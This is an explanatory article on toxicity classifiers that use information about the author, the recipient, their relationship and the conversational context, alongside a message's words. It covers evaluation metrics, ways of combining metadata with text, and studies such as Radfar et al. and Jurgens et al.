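# Toxicity classifiers that use information about the author, the recipient and the context

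## What does a toxicity classifier read, and what does it leave out?

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely a message is to be abusive, hateful or harassing. News sites, social networks, online games and chatbot makers use them because people post far more than moderators can read. Most classifiers take only the words of the message as input.

The message "I know where you live, idiot" is a joke when a friend sends it to someone who has cancelled dinner for the third time, but a threat when a stranger sends it after an argument in a comment section. A classifier that reads only the text can't distinguish the two, because the wording is identical.

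Suppose the users of a platform send that exact sentence 100 times, 90 times as a joke between friends and 10 times as a threat to a stranger. A program whose only input is the text must give all 100 copies the same score, so the platform must either delete the 90 jokes along with the threats or leave all 10 threats online. The most accurate score the program can give is 0.10, the share of copies that are threats, which doesn't help identify which copies those are. A better language model would not change that, but one more input, such as whether the two accounts follow each other, could separate most of the jokes from the threats.

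It is harder to say how often real messages are ambiguous in this way. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, re-examined a set of tweets that annotators had labelled twice, once alone and once with up to five earlier tweets in view. The majority label changed for 1,070 tweets, or 12 percent, and 81 percent of the changes went from toxic to harmless. One of the three researchers reread all 1,070 and judged that the earlier tweets had been needed in 55 percent of them. In the rest, the annotators had made a mistake in one of the rounds or the tweet was unclear either way. By this one reader's judgement, then, the earlier tweets were needed for about 7 percent of the whole set. The figure covers only the effect of seeing earlier tweets, since the annotators learned nothing more about who the people were. Public tweets may well also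 contain fewer private jokes than a group chat does.

### From labels to decisions

Developers build a classifier by collecting messages, paying people to label them, and fitting a statistical model that predicts the labels from the text. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a typical modern mixture of training data for the company's free moderation model: real-world data with identifying details removed, expert labels, and synthetic examples written to fill gaps.

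The labels vary in meaning. Perspective, a free scoring service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, has long been the standard tool in research. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Other classifiers target narrower categories, such as hate speech or threats. *A survey of textual cyber abuse detection using cutting-edge language models* (Diaz-Garcia and Carvalho, 2025) also covers trolling, doxing (publishing someone's private details) and cyberbullying, which it describes as intentional, repeated cruelty towards peers. A program that receives only one message can't check whether the cruelty is repeated or whether the sender and recipient are peers.

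The output is usually a number between 0 and 1. The operator of a site picks a threshold, and the software flags every message that scores above it. The operator separately chooses what happens to flagged messages. Jigsaw suggests that sites warn commenters, help moderators with their review, or let readers filter what they see. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists filtering, human review and action against the accounts that send flagged content, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than as automatic blocking decisions. The French company Mistral AI does offer automatic blocking for chatbots. In its *Moderation & Guardrailing*, a request that crosses a threshold gets an error message and never reaches the chatbot. The same score can lead to a warning or a suspension, and a mistaken suspension does much more harm than a mistaken warning, which would only briefly irritate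 the friend with the cancelled dinner.

### Four kinds of missing information

The information that would settle the example falls into four kinds, which concern the author, the relationship, the setting and the conversation.

The author is the person who wrote the message, and the recipient is the person it addresses. Useful facts about an author include age, gender, what the account has posted before and whether moderators have acted against it. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *Categorization of features considered by the detection models*, an appendix to their review of intent in abuse detection, cite research models that use an account's past activity, location and follower counts. They also point out that some words are acceptable among some users and abusive from others. Slurs that a minority has reclaimed for its own use are a familiar example.

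A relationship feature describes how the author and recipient are connected, such as whether they are mutual followers or strangers. It belongs to the pair, so neither person's profile contains it. Without it, a classifier that relies on the author's record could miss a threat to a stranger from someone with a spotless record, or flag a joke between friends because its author has a bad one. Wang and colleagues mention a 2020 study by Ziems and colleagues that compared the Twitter timelines of author and target to capture their relationship.

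The setting is the platform, the community or the occasion. "I'm going to kill you" is ordinary talk during a match in a shooting game, but it is more likely to be a threat in a private message to the same player an hour later. Communities also set their own rules, so some forums allow swearing that others delete.

Conversational context means the messages that came before the one being classified. Among the tweets that Anuchitanukul and colleagues sorted, those whose labels changed from toxic to harmless mostly came from neutral conversations, about food or family for instance, in which people swore for emphasis. Context can also make a bland message toxic, such as "yes, all of them" in reply to a question about which people deserve to die.

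Metadata is any information about a message other than its content, including facts about the author and recipient, their relationship, when the message was sent and in what setting. Conversational context is text, so it is easier than metadata to feed to a language model, though a program can also reduce it to metadata such as the number of earlier messages between two people. Likes and shares are also metadata, but a system that acts before publication can't use them because they exist only once people have seen the message.

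Text features are numbers computed from the message itself, such as its length, its count of swear words or its emotional tone. Two identical messages always have the same text features, whoever sends them, while their metadata can differ. Hashtags therefore count as text features, and so does the fact that a message mentions another user, but that user's relationship to the author does not. Text features can help a weak model that has missed something in the wording, but they can't distinguish a message sent by a friend from the same message sent by a stranger. If researchers add swear-word counts and follower counts in one step and report a single improvement, nobody can tell which of them produced it.

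### How to count a classifier's errors

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 messages, of which 100 are toxic. The counts are invented.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of messages in a group that are toxic (here 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent). Recall is the share of toxic messages that the classifier flags (80 of 100, or 80 percent). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are toxic (80 of 125, or 64 percent). The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags (45 of 900, or 5 percent). Some studies classify users instead of messages, so their fractions count users.

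F1 combines precision and recall into one number by dividing twice their product by their sum. Here that is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. F1 is always closer to the lower of the two values, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Plain accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier gets right, is a poor measure when toxic messages are rare. It is 93.5 percent in the table, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 90 percent.

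All of these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold, but AUC does not. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if two toxic messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the toxic message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs. That gives an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

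The base rate of toxic messages deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it affects precision. If the classifier from the table were used in a quieter forum where 2 percent of messages are toxic, with the same recall and false positive rate, then out of 1,000 messages it would catch 16 of the 20 toxic ones and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Its precision would drop from 64 percent to 25 percent. Base rates also differ within a single platform. If strangers abuse each other more often than friends do, a classifier with a relationship feature can improve by raising the score of every message between strangers, but this makes it more likely to flag the harmless ones.

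Jigsaw normalises Perspective's scores against a dataset that is half toxic and half harmless, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, so the scores assume a base rate of 50 percent. Even if a score of 0.9 were an exact probability of toxicity on such a dataset, it would mean a probability of only 50 percent in a forum where 10 percent of comments are toxic, and about 16 percent where 2 percent are. Hartmann and colleagues also find that the actual scores do not match any interpretable real-world quantity.

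Experiments with author information can also suffer from author leakage, where the same authors appear in the training data and the test data, so a model can score well by recognising them. For example, if one account wrote 50 of the toxic training messages and 20 of the toxic test messages, a model that has only learned to flag that account can score well on the test but will do poorly on accounts it has no data on.

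### What the classifiers of late 2026 accept

At its peak, Perspective processed 500 million requests a day, Hartmann and colleagues write, and the New York Times was among the publishers that built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help to users who need to move elsewhere. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this sort.

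Perspective's documentation allows for more input than the comment itself. Google's *Class* reference page lists a field named "context" for what the comment replies to, such as an article or an earlier comment. Google also documents a version of this field that holds a list of messages, as in a forum thread. Another field identifies the client's community, so that Google could "explore building community-specific models". There is no field for the author's traits or for the recipient.

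The context field seems never to have affected a score. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), the researchers supplied the preceding post by joining it to the text of the comment. Perspective's errors grew on the comments whose toxicity depended most on that post. The researchers thought this was probably because the people who labelled its training data had not seen preceding posts. *Encouraging Emotion Regulation in Social Media Conversations through Self-Reflection* (2023) stated that the service did not take a comment's context into account, and in 2026 Hartmann and colleagues still described its input as isolated text. According to Google's documentation, however, the service may store the context by default, for debugging. So a site that filled in the field may have given Google its users' conversations without any effect on the scores it received.

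Most of the other dedicated services are no broader. OpenAI's moderation endpoint takes text and images and returns scores in thirteen categories. One category covers harassing language "towards any target", but the developer has no separate field to identify the target. Microsoft's *AnalyzeTextOptions interface*, the reference page for text requests to its Azure AI Content Safety service, has fields only for the text, the harm categories, lists of banned terms and the output format. Detoxify, the most used open-source alternative to Perspective, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Its documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

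Vendors have adopted conversational context more than metadata. Mistral AI has one endpoint for raw text and another for conversations, and trained its model to classify the last message in light of the earlier ones. *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026), released in March, can process very long conversations. Moderation API, a smaller vendor, also lets customers send an identifier for the author and another for the chat thread. Its *Context awareness for message moderation* gives the examples of a phone number and a swear word, each spelled out one character per message. To catch these, the identifiers only need to show which messages belong together, and they don't provide the author's age or relationship to a recipient.

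Prompted language models are the newest option. Such a model takes a written policy and the content as input and outputs whether the content breaks the policy, rather than learning a fixed idea of toxicity from labelled examples. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma work this way, and so does the model in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which can classify single messages or full chats. On the support forum for Discourse, a forum software, users who are losing its Perspective plugin are advised to switch to general language models. Since the input is free text, an operator could add that the author and recipient have followed each other for three years. Experiments would have to show whether the model gives this information the right weight.

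Speed and cost also limit the use of prompted models. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to run easily on all of a platform's content, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it. In some domains, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers on content from its own products and passes only the content they select to a larger reasoning model. If a platform used this design with first-stage classifiers that read only text, a stalker's politely worded message would probably never reach the larger model, which could have used the metadata.

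A longer input does not guarantee a better judgement. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested existing classifiers, including OpenAI's, on posts about eight identity groups, using labels from members of those groups. Average accuracy was 63.6 percent overall and 59.6 percent on posts with surrounding comments. About 40 percent of the posts were toxic, so a program that flagged nothing would have scored roughly 60 percent. A language model wrote the surrounding comments, so accuracy on real threads might be higher or lower.

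Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to accept the speaker, the target and the preceding conversation as inputs, and to report when these are missing instead of scoring as if they did not matter. Developers will have little data to train such a classifier on, because popular datasets often lack both the preceding comment and the speaker's identity, as Suvarna and colleagues note. General-purpose services face a further difficulty because every customer can send text, but the available metadata differ between platforms.

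## How are metadata and text features combined with the words of a message?

A platform that knows how the author and recipient are connected can correct a text-only score with one multiplication. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that a message is toxic divided by the probability that it is harmless. A 50 percent probability of toxicity gives odds of 1, and 75 percent gives odds of 3.

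Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, multiplies the odds by how much more often that evidence accompanies toxic messages than harmless ones. Suppose that words and relationship are independent given the label. In other words, toxic messages contain the same mix of wordings whoever the recipient is, and so do harmless ones. The relationship then contributes one factor of its own:

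odds from words and relationship = odds from words × (odds in the group / odds overall)

For example, in *Characterizing Variation in Toxic Language by Social Context*, Radfar, Shivaram and Culotta (2020) found that 53 percent of all the tweets they labelled were toxic, compared with 75 percent of those between strangers and 28 percent of those between mutual followers. As odds, these are 1.128, 3 and 0.389. The relationship therefore multiplies the odds from the text by 2.66 for strangers (3 / 1.128) and by 0.345 for mutual followers (0.389 / 1.128).

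| Probability from the text alone | Between strangers | Between mutual followers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 4% |
| 50% | 73% | 26% |
| 95% | 98% | 87% |

The combined model clearly classifies messages that the text model alone leaves uncertain, and it still classifies messages with unmistakably toxic wording as toxic, even between friends.

The percentages are much too high for ordinary traffic, because the researchers collected only tweets that contained at least one of 56 offensive terms. A platform would have to measure its own percentages. The overall odds must also match the text model's training data, because the model's score already includes those odds.

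A platform can make the same correction by adjusting the threshold instead of the scores. Flagging every message with a corrected probability above 50 percent is equivalent to flagging messages between strangers that score above 27 percent on text alone and messages between mutual followers that score above 74 percent. Separate thresholds suit a site that buys its scores from an outside service and can't retrain the model. However, the method requires scores that can be read as probabilities, and many classifiers don't produce them.

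### Words that change with the relationship

One multiplier per group treats all words alike, but Radfar and colleagues found that the relationship affects some words much more than others. They trained a separate logistic regression for each kind of relationship. This simple model gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and converts the sum into a probability. The standardised weight of "stupid" was 6.7 between strangers but only 0.4 between mutual followers, while the weight of "dumb" fell less, from 5.1 to 2.9. Some sexual insults strongly indicated toxicity in every relationship.

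When the effect of one input depends on the value of another, statisticians speak of an interaction. It needs a term of its own:

log-odds = constant + word weights + group weight + weights for pairs of word and group

Without the last term, this is the same as the odds rule, because adding to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds.

The easiest way to train a model on the relationship between author and recipient is to add it as a category. Radfar and colleagues used four extra inputs, for mutual followers, strangers, an author who follows the recipient and a recipient who follows the author. The input that applies is 1 and the others are 0. In a logistic regression, this adds a weight for each group, but each word still has the same weight in every group. Training a separate classifier for each group lets every word's weight differ between groups, but gives each classifier much less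 data to learn from.

In their test, the lack of data mattered more. AUC was 0.769 with text alone, 0.823 with the added category and 0.808 with four separate classifiers, which had between 1,469 and 2,179 labelled tweets each instead of 6,774. The researchers also gave the category to two models that can find interactions by themselves, a random forest and a recurrent neural network. A random forest combines many decision trees, and a tree can first split the messages by relationship and then look for "stupid" only among strangers. A recurrent neural network processes the words in order. AUC rose by 0.046 and 0.043 respectively, slightly less than the 0.054 gain for plain logistic regression. With this little data, most of the benefit seems to have come from the shifted starting point. A platform with millions of labelled messages might benefit more from the interactions.

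### Joining two models

Metadata can also consist of hundreds of numbers rather than four categories. A developer can then represent the text and the metadata as separate lists of numbers, and has to decide when to combine them. *Conversation-Based Multimodal Abuse Detection Through Text and Graph Embeddings* (Cécillon, Labatut and Dufour, 2025) compares three ways to do this. Early fusion joins the two lists end to end and trains one classifier on the result. Late fusion trains a separate classifier on each list and a third on their two scores. Hybrid fusion trains a single classifier on both the lists and the scores.

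The data were 2,545 chat messages from the French online game SpaceOrigin, 655 of them abusive. A French language model turned each message into 1,024 numbers. Another 477 numbers described the pattern of exchanges around the message, such as how central its author was, without using the words. The text alone reached an F1 of 81.0 (out of 100, averaged over the abusive and harmless classes), and the pattern of exchanges alone reached 83.4. Combining the two gave 86.8 with early fusion, 86.2 with late fusion and 87.1 with hybrid fusion.

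Late fusion thus lost very little by reducing 1,501 numbers to two scores. The choice of inputs mattered more. When Cécillon and colleagues fused two different French language models, the best result was 80.3, slightly below the better model alone. The exchange pattern helped because it captured information that the text lacked. Part of that information was other users' reactions, in messages sent after the one being classified, and a filter that acts before publication does not have those messages.

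Voting is a cruder form of late fusion. Several classifiers each label a message toxic or harmless, and the system takes the majority decision. This requires no further classifier, but a plain vote gives a near-certain decision the same weight as a guess. *User-Aware Multilingual Abusive Content Detection in Social Media* (Rehman, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) combines fusion and voting for comments in a dozen languages used in India. One module learns from social data such as likes, reports and the user's history, another learns from the text, and a joint module learns from both. A majority vote that takes confidence into account then makes the final decision. The paper reports average F1 gains of 4.08 and 9.52 percent over earlier methods on two datasets. The system also included new text cleaning and a list of more than 17,000 abusive words, so these gains do not isolate the value of the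 social data.

### A neural network with two branches

A neural network can learn to represent the text and the metadata, and to combine them, in one training run. Founta, Chatzakou and colleagues built an influential early example in *A Unified Deep Learning Architecture for Abuse Detection* (2018). Its text model is long outdated, but the paper is unusually clear about what each kind of input contributed.

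The text branch cuts a tweet to 30 words and replaces each word with 200 numbers that represent its meaning, learned beforehand from a large collection of tweets. A recurrent layer processes the words in order and outputs 128 numbers. The metadata branch rescales its inputs so that a follower count in the thousands doesn't outweigh a ratio below 1. It then passes them through five layers that narrow from 512 units to 32, and a sixth layer that outputs 128 numbers. The network joins the two sets of 128 numbers, and a final layer turns them into a probability for each class.

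That final layer only adds weighted contributions from the two branches, so the metadata change a message's log-odds of toxicity by the same amount whatever its words are, as in the odds rule. The network can learn that an account is risky and that "stupid" is a warning sign, but not that "stupid" is harmless from one account and hostile from another. Adding a shared layer before the final one would remove this limit.

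Founta and colleagues trained the text and metadata branches of their network alternately, because training both at once worked less well. On its own, the metadata branch needed 7 to 12 passes through the data and the text branch 25 to 40, so in joint training the metadata branch began to overfit while the text branch was still learning. In the alternating method, every batch of tweets runs through the whole network, but the training step adjusts only the text branch on one batch and only the metadata branch on the next. The order switches after each full pass, so that both branches learn from all the data. AUC on their cyberbullying data was 0.92 for the text alone, 0.94 with joint training on both inputs and 0.96 with alternation, so alternating raised AUC by about as much as adding the metadata had.

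These data were 6,091 tweets by 891 users about GamerGate, a controversy in video gaming that led to a great deal of harassment. Chatzakou and colleagues had collected them in 2016. About 14 percent carried the label "bullying" or "aggressive". Founta and colleagues trained the network on different sets of inputs:

| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Network data only | 0.641 |
| User data only | 0.806 |
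| User and network data | 0.915 |
| Text only | 0.915 |
| Text and text features | 0.930 |
| Text and network data | 0.931 |
| Text and user data | 0.938 |
| Text, user and network data | 0.955 |
| All of these | 0.961 |

User data here include the author's follower count, number of posts and account age. Network data describe the author's position among other accounts, how often the author follows back, and the difference in standing between the author and the people the tweet mentions. The paper also counts text features as metadata.

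User and network data alone did as well as the text. The labels probably explain much of this. Crowdworkers had judged batches of tweets, each from one user, and Founta and colleagues gave every tweet the label of its batch. A bully's harmless tweet therefore counts as bullying, which favours any input that describes the user. The dataset also had about seven tweets per user, and the researchers do not mention keeping each user's tweets together when they split the data for testing. If the same users appeared in both the training and test data, this author leakage could have raised the scores, since follower count and account age together come close to identifying an account.

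A better text model can make up for part of the missing metadata. *Predictive Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection on Twitter* (2018) describes a classifier that uses only the tweet. Its reported F1 score is 3 points higher than that of Founta and colleagues' text branch and slightly lower than that of their full network.

### Learning from a user's neighbours

Summary numbers such as a follower count leave out who the followers are, whereas graph methods use the accounts and their connections directly. In *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019) built a graph of 1,836 Twitter authors, connecting two authors if either followed the other. They then used node2vec to give each author a list of 200 numbers from which a model can predict the author's neighbours. Authors in the same social circle get similar lists. The researchers appended the author's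 list to the text representation of each tweet, which is another example of early fusion. About 400 authors had no connections within the graph, so their lists were all zeros.

Node2vec uses only the connections between users, not what their neighbours write. It also has to process the whole graph again whenever someone new joins, which happens constantly on a large platform.

GraphSAGE, which Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, introduced, avoids both problems. It learns a rule for computing a user's numbers instead of storing numbers for each user. Every user starts with a list of known features, for example a summary of their posts and their activity. The rule then has four steps:

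1. Draw a fixed-size random sample of the user's neighbours.
2. Average the neighbours' lists, position by position.
3. Put this average next to the user's own list and pass both through a learned layer, which decides how much each number counts.
4. Rescale the result to a standard length and use it as the user's new list.

Suppose the list held one number, the share of a user's posts that contain slurs. If a user had a share of 0.05 and three neighbours had shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the learned layer would receive the pair (0.05, 0.3), where 0.3 is the neighbours' average. Training might give that average half the weight of the user's own share, or no weight.

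The model applies these steps to all users at once, then repeats them. In the second round, the neighbours' lists already contain information about their own neighbours, so each user's list covers accounts two steps away. Hamilton and colleagues stopped at two rounds and sampled 25 neighbours in one and 10 in the other, so the model uses at most 250 accounts at the outer step, however popular a user is. Because the learned layers are the same for everyone, the rule also works for a new account, provided it has some features and connections.

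Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale (2021), in *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection*, applied GraphSAGE to 4,972 labelled Twitter users within a retweet network of about 100,000, to find hateful users rather than hateful messages. An ordinary neural network with text and user features reached an F1 of 51.7 and an AUC of 88.2 (both out of 100). Adding hand-made network measures raised F1 to 54.2 but lowered AUC to 87.2. GraphSAGE reached 57.5 and 90.8, and it wrongly flagged fewer African-American users. Ahmed and colleagues also tried versions that take the maximum over the neighbours or learn a weight for each, but plain averaging had the best F1.

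The gain looks smaller next to the simplest baseline, a logistic regression without network information, which had an AUC of 89.9. Averaging over neighbours also makes a harmless user with hateful contacts more likely to be wrongly flagged than the same user with harmless contacts.

### Writing metadata into a prompt

A developer who prompts a language model can state the metadata in a sentence. *Words Like Knives* (2025) does this with the history of a relationship. Its prompt includes the remark "You should spend more time at home with me", which the model should treat as very problematic if the speaker has been emotionally controlling, but as hardly problematic if the speaker is grieving and misses their partner. In principle, this method handles interactions between metadata and words better than any other, because the model can interpret each word in light of the relationship.

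Other prompts supply the setting or the conversation. With one template in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the model judges whether a message would be acceptable from "a person you just met online". It therefore judges every message, even a joke between old friends, as if it were between strangers. A second template includes an earlier Wikipedia comment, but the model judges only the reply. The prompt in *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) includes an Instagram conversation, and the model judges the last message. The model then has to infer any relationship between the people from how they talk.

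The effect of adding the words "mutual followers" to a prompt may not match how the share of toxic messages on the platform differs between mutual followers and other users. An operator could check by submitting the same messages twice, described first as sent between strangers and then as sent between friends, and comparing the change in scores with the difference in the share of toxic messages between those two groups in a labelled sample.

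### Do text features still help?

Text features are much easier to obtain than metadata because they require only the message itself. Radfar and colleagues included length in all their models on the theory that toxic tweets tend to be longer. Profanity counts come from word lists. The share of capital letters is a rough measure of shouting, and a sentiment score rates how positive or negative the wording is.

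Metadata and text features are easy to add to a modern language model. BERT, a language model from 2018 that many classifiers build on, condenses a message into one list of numbers. *UMass PCL at SemEval-2022 Task 4* (2022), an entry in a competition to detect condescending language, adds to that list counts of features such as words, exclamation marks and adjectives. The final layer learns weights for these counts while BERT is trained on the task.

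Such counts should be mostly redundant because the model has already processed the text, and several experiments point that way. In the SpaceOrigin data, 29 hand-made text features scored 75.2 on their own, about 6 points below the best language model. Cécillon and colleagues then added the share of capitals to each of their five text models, and no score rose by as much as half a point. *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) reports no gain from adding length, capitals and sentiment to BERT, although its task was to predict which posts become controversial. In Founta and colleagues' model, adding text features to the text raised the AUC by 0.015, but by only 0.006 when the model already had user and network data.

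Word lists have worked slightly better. *HurtBERT* (Koufakou, Pamungkas and colleagues, 2020) used a lexicon that sorts offensive words into 17 categories, such as ethnic slurs and animal names, and gave BERT the categories of the words in each message. Its better version beat plain BERT on four of six datasets. F1 rose from 0.533 to 0.562 on one of these, but only from 0.836 to 0.838 on another, which is well within the variation between training runs. The lexicon sometimes helped more when a model was tested on a dataset it had not been trained on. For one pair of training and test datasets, F1 rose from 0.406 to 0.462, but for another it fell from 0.583 to 0.551.

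*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025), which classified replies on Twitter, reports the largest gain. BERT had an F1 of 0.70 on the text of the reply and the tweet it answered, 0.74 with text counts added, and 0.82 with a further set of features that mixed sentiment scores with likes and retweets. Adding details of the target's account did not improve the score further. The gain may not carry over to other systems. The labels came from Perspective, which scores the text alone, so features of the text had an advantage over facts about people. BERT also did surprisingly badly, since a random forest that used only the words of the reply reached 0.84, and the counts may only have made up for a poorly trained text model. This version of BERT also converts all text to lower case, so a count of capitalised words restores information that it would otherwise lose.

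## Does it help to know the relationship between author and recipient?

Radfar and colleagues ran the most direct test of a relationship feature, using Twitter data. From January to March 2019 they collected about 178,000 replies that mentioned another user and contained at least one of 56 offensive terms. They looked up who followed whom as soon as each tweet arrived, before this could change. Three students, one of them a co-author, labelled 6,774 of the tweets. Two read each tweet, and the third settled disagreements, which arose in 15 percent of cases. A tweet counted as toxic if it directed harassing, threatening, offensive or harsh language at a specific person or group.

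| Relationship | Labelled tweets | Toxic | Deleted within two weeks (all collected tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual followers | 2,179 | 28% | 9.6% |
| Only the recipient follows the author | 1,469 | 58% | 12.8% |
| Only the author follows the recipient | 1,610 | 61% | 11.4% |
| Neither follows the other | 1,516 | 75% | 15.0% |

The 61 percent surprised the researchers, since these authors had chosen to follow the people they insulted. They suggest "hate-following" and targeted trolling as explanations. Many of the tweets between strangers were replies to better-known people, such as politicians from an opposing party, and the recipients had 225,000 followers on average (though the median was only 1,300). Part of the difference between strangers and mutual followers may therefore arise because strangers were often arguing with public figures, while mutual followers were chatting. The difference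 might be smaller on a platform without public figures.

Adding the relationship as one more input improved all three types of model:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.733 → 0.765 | 0.696 → 0.759 | 0.714 → 0.762 |
| Random forest | 0.724 → 0.737 | 0.719 → 0.794 | 0.722 → 0.765 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.708 → 0.746 | 0.703 → 0.747 | 0.706 → 0.746 |

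The four separate classifiers trailed the single added input on F1 as well as on AUC, with 0.748.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because more than half of the tweets were toxic. Flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 0.69. Flagging every tweet except those between mutual followers, without using the text, would give 0.73, slightly more than any of the three text models. The text models rank the tweets better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, compared with about 0.70 for the relationship alone. Combining text and relationship works better than using either alone, so each provides information that the other lacks.

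Adding the relationship corrected some of logistic regression's errors. It now correctly classified "What the fuck is wrong with you?" as toxic between strangers and "Kiss my ass" as harmless between mutual followers. In the separate models, "stupid" and "bastard" indicated toxicity less strongly between mutual followers than between strangers. The weight of "bastard", for example, was 1.5 instead of 3.1. When only the recipient followed the author, "shut" and "weird" indicated toxicity more strongly than usual. Such messages often come from a well-known person snapping back at a follower.

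Author leakage is unlikely to explain the gain, since an input with only four possible values can't identify anybody. A bigger worry is that the relationship may have influenced the labels. Radfar and colleagues let the students look up context for each tweet but do not say whether the students checked who followed whom. A student who opened the thread and saw the recipient laughing had learned something real about the tweet. But if students assumed a tweet was a joke because the two accounts followed each other, the classifier would score well by reproducing that assumption.

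The deletions are a partial check on the students' labels, because the students didn't decide which tweets were deleted. Tweets between strangers disappeared 1.6 times as often as tweets between mutual followers, whereas the students labelled them toxic 2.7 times as often. This supports a real difference in toxicity, though perhaps a smaller one than the labels suggest. It's weak evidence, since people delete tweets for many reasons and may be quicker to report a stranger than a friend.

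### Friends, bosses and landlords

*Your spouse needs professional help* (Jurgens, Seth and colleagues, 2023) uses 49 named relationships, including best friend, ex-partner, landlord and rival. These are more specific than a follower tie, which does not distinguish a sister from a boss. The researchers collected 12,236 judgements of whether a message would offend the listener or make them uncomfortable if it came from someone in a given relationship to them. For example, "You need to get out more" was acceptable from a friend or a parent but not from a complete stranger.

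The researchers deliberately looked for messages of this kind. They wrote 401 themselves and took others from Reddit comments that an early version of their model had picked out as likely to depend on the relationship. They skipped comments that would be offensive from anyone. The dataset can therefore be used to measure how well a model handles such messages, but not how common they are.

All five annotators co-wrote the paper. In a trial round, two of them agreed only moderately on what was appropriate, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of their disagreements were about what a message meant, and after they settled the meanings, the score rose to 0.92. This suggests the two had similar norms, but they were colleagues who had discussed the task at length. Jurgens and colleagues acknowledge that people of another age or culture might judge appropriateness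 differently.

Six language models were trained on each message together with a description of the relationship between its author and recipient. The best, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL, reached an F1 of 0.70 at finding inappropriate messages. Random guessing scored 0.40, and Perspective, which received only the message, scored 0.16 because it flagged only 10 percent of the inappropriate ones.

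The comparison with Perspective is weak evidence about whether knowing the relationship helps. Asking your boss "So how was the date last night bro" is inappropriate, but it isn't toxic by Perspective's definition, so a toxicity classifier should not flag it. A fairer comparison would be with the same model trained on the same judgements without the relationship, which the paper does not include. The experiment shows that a language model can learn which relationships permit which remarks, but it doesn't measure how much the model gains from being told the relationship.

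F1 also varied widely around the average. It was 0.89 for messages from a boss to an employee and 0.79 between complete strangers, but 0.18 between best friends and 0.13 between friends. Part of the gap arises because F1 tends to be low when few messages are inappropriate, and friends can say almost anything to each other without it being inappropriate. But the model also missed about six in seven inappropriate messages between friends, and about seven in eight of its flags were wrong. These figures are imprecise because the test set had only 2,029 judgements for all 49 relationships. The model had 335 training examples for friends and 330 for bosses, so the gap isn't due to having fewer examples for friends. Jurgens and colleagues suspect that the model needs far more examples for friends and siblings because they talk about so many things and the line between teasing and hurting is so fine.

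The model also judged family relationships poorly when all of them were removed from the training data, and the same happened with social relationships, which range from best friends to strangers. Results improved, however, for work relationships, for fixed roles such as doctor and patient, and for fans and their heroes when the model had never trained on them. In those relationships, an unusual topic is often enough to make a message inappropriate, and a language model can work that out from general knowledge. The model apparently did not learn broader principles about closeness and power that it could apply to a new relationship. A platform would therefore need labelled messages between friends and between relatives, which are the most private and the hardest to obtain.

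Jurgens and colleagues also estimated how often the relationship matters in ordinary conversation. They took 47,801 lines of film dialogue, each with a known relationship between the speakers, and used their model to classify each line as if it had been spoken in other relationships. About 19 percent of the lines that were acceptable as spoken were classified as inappropriate in at least one other relationship. The share for toxicity is probably lower, because screenwriters favour charged conversations, "inappropriate" is broader than "toxic", and the model tends to flag too many lines. Each line was also tested with more than a dozen other relationships, so even rare false alarms would inflate the figure.

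The trained model was somewhat useful even when the relationship was unknown. The researchers had it judge each Reddit comment in every relationship, then gave its judgments to a simple classifier for condescension. On balanced data, this classifier reached an F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for a large BERT model that read the text. On data with a more realistic mix of comments, BERT scored higher, with 0.68 compared with 0.62.

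### Measuring a tie from its traces

Platforms know how often two users write to each other and which accounts they both follow, but they rarely know whether the two are cousins or whether one employs the other. Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter (2020), in *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced*, built relationship features from such activity data to detect cyberbullying.

One group of features measures how much two users' networks overlap:

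overlap = accounts that both users follow / accounts that at least one of them follows

If the author follows 100 accounts and the target follows 60, with 20 in common, the overlap is 20 / 140, or 0.14. Variants compare the two users' followers, or count the accounts that link one user to the other through a chain of follows. Other features count how often each user has mentioned the other and compare the vocabulary of their past tweets.

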